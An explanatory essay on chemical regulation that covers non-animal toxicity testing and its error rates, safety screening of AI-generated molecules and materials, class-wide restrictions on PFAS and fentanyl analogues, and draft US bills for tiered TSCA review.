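A single limit on mirror DNA would cover a whole category of molecules, including sequences nobody has yet written. Regulators of ordinary chemicals usually assess one substance at a time. They could assess more by testing faster, deciding on whole families together, or giving familiar substances a shorter review.

### From a cell test to a dose

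New approach methodologies, such as cell assays and computer models, are ways to test a substance for hazards without using whole animals. A standard cancer study doses rats or mice for about two years. Many cell assays take days, and a computer model takes seconds.

In a cell assay, technicians expose cells to rising concentrations of a chemical and note the lowest one that has an effect. Regulators need to know what dose would produce that concentration in a person, so a model estimates how quickly the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes the chemical. Suppose the cells react at 10 micromoles per litre, and the model predicts that a daily intake of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight would produce 2 micromoles per litre in the blood. A daily intake of 5 milligrams per kilogram would then bring the blood to the level that affected the cells. If people take in 0.005 milligrams per kilogram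 a day, their intake is a thousandth of that dose.

Computer models can also estimate a hazard without new tests. Some check a molecule for fragments that chemists associate with harm. Others use results from animal or cell tests on similar chemicals, a practice toxicologists call read-across. EPA's structure activity team uses this method on new chemicals.

### What EPA and FDA accept

On June 2, 2026, EPA (2026) announced 13 additions to its list of accepted alternative test methods, the first update since 2021. The additions include an eye damage test on laboratory-grown human tissue, a fish toxicity test on gill cells, and a set of assays on processes in brain development. EPA's *List of Alternative Test Methods and Strategies (or New Approach Methodologies)* (2026) also marks about 13 computer tools and databases as new.

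EPA expects to use most of these methods alongside other evidence rather than alone. They are most developed for skin and eye irritation. Arnold & Porter report that EPA now gives priority to non-animal methods when it judges whether a new chemical irritates or corrodes skin. Cancer, birth defects and slow organ damage are harder to reproduce in a dish because they involve many tissues over a long time. EPA has nevertheless begun to use alternatives to animal tests for cancer. It says that using them to evaluate two plastic softeners spared about 1,600 mice and rats.

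EPA wants to end testing on mammals by 2035, but its reviewers may still reject results from methods on its list of alternatives to animal testing. Bergeson & Campbell point out that pesticide makers still face detailed requirements for studies in several species.

In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its own plan to make animal studies the exception in safety testing within three to five years, beginning with monoclonal antibodies, a large group of protein drugs. Animal tests of these drugs are often poor predictors of effects in people because an antibody designed for a human protein may not bind to the animal's version. Congress had removed the legal requirement for animal tests of drugs in December 2022, so the FDA could start without a new law. Companies may still run the tests if they fear that reviewers will ask for them later.

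### How often the methods are wrong

The best-validated alternatives predict skin allergies. One approach tests whether a chemical binds to proteins, whether it activates skin cells, and whether it activates the immune cells that start an allergic reaction. It then classifies the chemical by the result that at least two of the three tests agree on. If each test were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time.

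The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which sets international test guidelines, compared the results of this approach with data from people. The approach correctly identified 89% of the substances that cause skin allergies and 88% of those that do not. The usual test on mice correctly identified 94% of the substances that cause allergies but only 22% of the harmless ones. The comparison covered only a few dozen substances, but it suggests that the cell tests predict skin allergies in people better overall.

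Repeating an animal test does not always give the same result, either. In 2018 Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues examined chemicals that laboratories had put through the same animal test more than once, and found that a repeat gave the same result 78% to 96% of the time, depending on the test. A new method that matched the animal result in 85% of cases might therefore be about as reliable as the animal test.

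Results for internal organs are encouraging but cover fewer substances. In 2022 scientists at the company Emulate and their collaborators tested 27 drugs on small chips lined with living human liver cells. The chips identified 87% of the drugs that harm the liver and raised no false alarms. With so few drugs tested, the true error rate could be much higher. Emulate also has a financial interest in the results because it sells the chips.

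In a broader 2020 study, Katie Paul Friedman of EPA and colleagues tested whether cell assays could set a cautious limit for chemicals with no animal data. For 448 chemicals, they converted the lowest active concentrations into doses and compared them with the lowest doses that had harmed animals. The estimate from cells was at least as cautious for 89% of the chemicals, and typically about a hundred times lower. The other 11% included many organophosphates, pesticides that attack the nervous system in a way the assays covered poorly. An 11% error rate is tolerable when officials are deciding which chemicals to study next, but it would be too high if chemicals that passed were never examined again.

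Faster tests may help less with new chemicals than their supporters hope. Richard Engler of Bergeson & Campbell, speaking for a group of chemical companies, told senators in March 2026 that missing data was not the main cause of delay. He blamed other problems, including unclear legal terms and EPA's caution. The Environmental Defense Fund says companies leave out basic facts about workers, which a cell assay cannot supply. Faster tests would probably help more with substances already on sale, because EPA needs to know which of tens of thousands are worth a three-year evaluation.

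### Molecules unlike any that toxicologists know

Computer models work best on molecules similar to the ones they learned from. Chemists often measure similarity by listing the small structural features of two molecules and calculating

similarity = features in both ÷ features in either.

If one molecule has 40 features, another has 50, and they share 30, then 60 features occur in at least one of them and the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. A prediction based on a neighbour at 0.9 deserves much more trust than one based on a neighbour at 0.3, but even a prediction from a close neighbour can be wrong. A small glass of methanol can blind or kill, although methanol differs from ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, by only one carbon atom and two hydrogens.

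This is a particular problem with AI-designed molecules, because people often use AI to find structures unlike known ones. *MolSafeEval* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety checker and applies it to the output of 28 programs that generate molecules. The checker finds the most similar compounds in a database of 83,925, and a language model then assesses the new molecule's safety from their records.

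They first tested the checker on known compounds whose core structures they had removed from the database. Its accuracy was about 74% for kidney toxicity and 85% for harm to the lungs and airways, and its accuracy for six other kinds of toxicity fell between those figures. This is a fair test of unfamiliar structures, but researchers had already studied all the test compounds, so the error rate for a radically new design could be higher. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the checker may miss toxic mechanisms that no known compound has.

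The share of generated molecules that the checker flagged as likely to cause cancer ranged from 8% for one program to 60% for another. For respiratory toxicity, it ranged from 48% to 94%. These are predictions, and when the share is low, most of the flags can be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 molecules are toxic, and the checker correctly classifies 80% of the toxic ones and 80% of the harmless ones. It will flag 8 toxic molecules and 18 harmless ones, so more than two-thirds of its warnings will be wrong. When it flags 94%, either nearly all the molecules are dangerous or the checker flags molecules of that kind too easily. Someone would have to make and test a sample of the molecules to find out.

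Xu and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the generators' training data, which probably contain many molecules that harm the lungs. They also found that a program's toxic and non-toxic molecules often scored about equally well on the property it was trying to improve, so designers might be able to discard the toxic ones without losing much of that property. But the program that improved its molecules most had 46% of them flagged for cancer, while the one with 8% flagged achieved little improvement.

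Drug companies already do some of this screening at the design stage. *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (Seal, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes more than a hundred new molecules at a time, looks up known molecules with a similarity above 0.7, and predicts properties such as danger to the heart. A regulator could also use a fixed cut-off like this, accepting predictions for molecules that closely resemble known ones and requiring laboratory tests for the rest. The test results would then improve the model's predictions for similar molecules.

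### Materials designed without an environmental check

Designers of new materials have no comparable practice. Mannan, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable Materials Discovery in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, find that generative models for materials optimise stability and useful properties, with no environmental assessment at any stage of design. They name GNoME and a similar Microsoft system, MatterGen. Both process millions of candidates, with no environmental limits in their goals, training data or filters on results.

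Mannan and colleagues want life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's pollution, energy use and toxic releases from the mining of its raw materials to its disposal. Analysts usually do this after a material has reached commercial scale, when a company has already chosen its suppliers and built its factory. This is a form of Collingridge's dilemma that better information could ease.

Assessing a material earlier is difficult because most of the damage depends on how people make and use it. Graphite and graphene are both pure carbon, but manufacturers make graphite in a high-temperature electric furnace and can grow graphene from vapour, with very different energy use and emissions. Databases hold millions of computed crystals but records of only thousands of industrial processes, mostly old ones. For a crystal that nobody has made, a program has to predict the recipe, then the factory,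 then the emissions, and each prediction adds uncertainty.

Mannan and colleagues propose borrowing figures from the closest existing industry. If a model predicts that a material needs heating to 1,100°C and slow cooling, the assessor could start from the figures for making ordinary glass. The result would be rough but might be good enough to rank ten candidates, which is all a designer needs at first. Their paper sets out a research programme, and nobody has yet shown that such a system changes which materials companies choose.

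Running a full assessment on every predicted crystal would be wasteful, since people will never make most of them. Teams could first screen for toxic or very scarce elements, and leave the more careful estimate until they have a shortlist for the laboratory. No regulator currently requires either step.

### Restricting a family at once

A class rule restricts every substance that fits a description, even if no one has tested or made it. Its main purpose is to stop companies or criminals from replacing a restricted substance with a chemically similar one. The Chemical Weapons Convention now applies class rules to some families of nerve agents, and two much larger attempts at such rules concern industrial chemicals and illegal drugs.

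PFAS are a family of fluorinated chemicals that manufacturers use to make non-stick pans, waterproof clothing, medical devices and computer chips. Their carbon-fluorine bonds are very strong, so PFAS either last in the environment for a very long time or break down into other PFAS that do. Governments used to deal with them one at a time. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants, added one well-known PFAS in 2009, another in 2019 and a third in 2022. Meanwhile, manufacturers moved to substitutes, some of which turned out to have similar problems.

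In January 2023, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed that the European Union restrict the whole family of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), more than 10,000 in all. The United States applied a similar rule to close relatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Illegal laboratories had been altering the molecule slightly each time the government banned a version of it, so in February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration issued a temporary order covering a range of alterations. Congress extended the order repeatedly before making it permanent.

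| | PFAS in the European Union | Fentanyl-related substances in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| What belongs to the class | Nearly any substance with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom of certain types | Fentanyl altered in one or more of five specified ways |
| Reason for treating members alike | They persist, or break down into something that does | Similar structures often have similar effects on the body |
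| Main exceptions | Active ingredients of medicines and pesticides; extra years for uses that lack substitutes | Approved medicines and substances already controlled by name; registered research |
| Status in December 2026 | Still a proposal | Permanent law since July 16, 2025 |

Critics of both object that they cover harmless substances too. Makers of fluoropolymers, the PFAS in non-stick coatings and industrial seals, argue that these molecules are too large to enter living cells. Supporters of the restriction answer that factories release smaller PFAS when they make the polymers, and that the polymers last indefinitely. Persistence is the strongest argument for restricting PFAS as a class, because nearly all of them share it. Toxicity is a weaker argument, because it varies widely and toxicologists have studied it in only a small fraction of them.

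The shared property is less certain for the fentanyl class. Critics of the law noted that some of the substances government scientists tested had little or no opioid activity, and that one seemed to act more like naloxone, the drug that reverses overdoses. A chemist needs a special registration to study such a substance, and a person caught with it can go to prison. The 2025 law made some research easier, but it did not include the quick process critics wanted for removing harmless substances from the class.

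Class rules can save a lot of time. If Europe's scientific committees finish at the end of 2026, as planned, their work on more than 10,000 PFAS will have taken about four years. EPA's evaluation of methylene chloride alone took three and a half years. But under a class rule, the arguments shift from individual substances to exceptions. The first consultation on PFAS drew more than 5,600 comments, many from companies that said they could not do without a particular use. The five governments revised the proposal in August 2025. After the committees report, the European Commission must still write the ban and member countries must vote on it. The fentanyl order was much faster because the agency used an emergency power and no lawful industry depended on the drugs.

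The effect on illegal laboratories is harder to judge. The Government Accountability Office found that police encounters with the newer fentanyl relatives fell by about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. But deaths from fentanyl itself kept rising, and some dealers turned to nitazenes, opioids with a different structure that the class does not cover. AI makes both the reach and the limits of a class rule more important. The rule immediately covers every variant an AI program proposes within the boundary, but someone can also ask the program for a molecule just outside it that has the same effect. A boundary based on persistence is harder to evade, because a company that finds a substitute that breaks down harmlessly has achieved the rule's purpose.

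### Shorter reviews and outside assessors

Whereas class rules apply the same decision to many chemicals, tiered review decides on each chemical separately but spends less time on familiar ones. Suppose an office has 20,000 staff hours to review 200 filings, or 100 hours each. If it reviews 120 familiar chemicals in 40 hours each, it has 190 hours for each of the other 80. This helps only if staff can tell which chemicals are familiar before reviewing them in full.

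Republicans on the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee released a draft bill on February 26, 2026 that would add four tiers to TSCA, separating well-known types of chemistry from new ones, according to the committee's *Summary of “The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act”*. JD Supra's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* says the tiers are based on novelty and complexity. A company could also get a faster review by paying an EPA-accredited outside assessor to certify its safety assessment before filing.

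The environmental law group Earthjustice argues against the draft in *Senate Republicans’ Sledgehammer To Our Nation’s Chemical Safety Law* (2026). It reads the tiers as giving priority review to some chemicals with serious health risks or missing data, which would leave EPA too little time to review them. It also says that a chemical certified by an outside assessor could be sold without restrictions if EPA did not act within a set period. That would bring back the default approvals that Congress abolished in 2016, and an understaffed agency would likely miss the deadline.

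Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, raised the conflict of interest at the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's hearing on March 4 (*A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026). She worried that a consulting firm might help one company prepare its filing and also act as an accredited assessor, and so end up "grading their own work". She added that the same scientists who now review chemicals would have to set up the scheme within 18 months.

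Outside assessors can work if somebody other than the applicant chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, some auditors were instead assigned to factories at random, were paid from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Under the American draft, EPA would accredit the assessors, but the companies would pay them. Engler cited EPA's Safer Choice label for cleaning products as a precedent. Outside reviewers check the ingredients against fixed criteria, and EPA makes the final decision.

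The House draft from January 2026 would instead have EPA prioritize chemicals that reduce risk or that supply chains need, and would let the agency exempt a chemical that another OECD country has approved. Mondaq's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026) reports that the draft would also set milestones, such as assigning a risk assessor within ten days and meeting the company within 30. These modest demands would make it easier to see where a case is stuck. Exempting chemicals approved abroad could save more work, but EPA would be relying on reviews that may have covered different uses.

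Both drafts would also raise the standard for restricting a new chemical. EPA would have to show that the chemical more likely than not presents an unreasonable risk, rather than that it "may" present one. Senator Alex Padilla objected that EPA could then do nothing about a chemical with a 45% chance of causing cancer in pregnant women. Engler replied that EPA now behaves as if it needs 99% confidence that a chemical is safe before leaving it unrestricted. He may be right that this is too strict, but a rule based only on probability doesn't account for the severity of the harm, so it would treat a 45% chance of a mild rash the same as a 45% chance of cancer.

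Neither draft is close to becoming law. By late June 2026 nobody had formally introduced either one, and Democrats had shown little enthusiasm for them, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. Congress then postponed the subject until after the November elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers. The new majority takes over in January 2027 and is unlikely to revive the drafts in their current form. The Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026), by a lawyer who has worked for trade associations, notes that any substantive change needs support from both parties.

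Freedhoff and Engler did agree on one reform, reviewing chemicals by category. Once EPA understands the hazard of a type of chemical, its staff don't have to work it out again for each new chemical in that category, though they still check how people will use it. Freedhoff said this approach, combined with priority treatment, had let EPA review chemicals for making computer chips in about a third of the usual time. Engler said EPA was preparing something similar for battery materials. Reviewing by category needs no new law, but someone has to write the standard assessment for each category, and EPA's 2027 budget request would cut about 61 full-time positions from its TSCA work.
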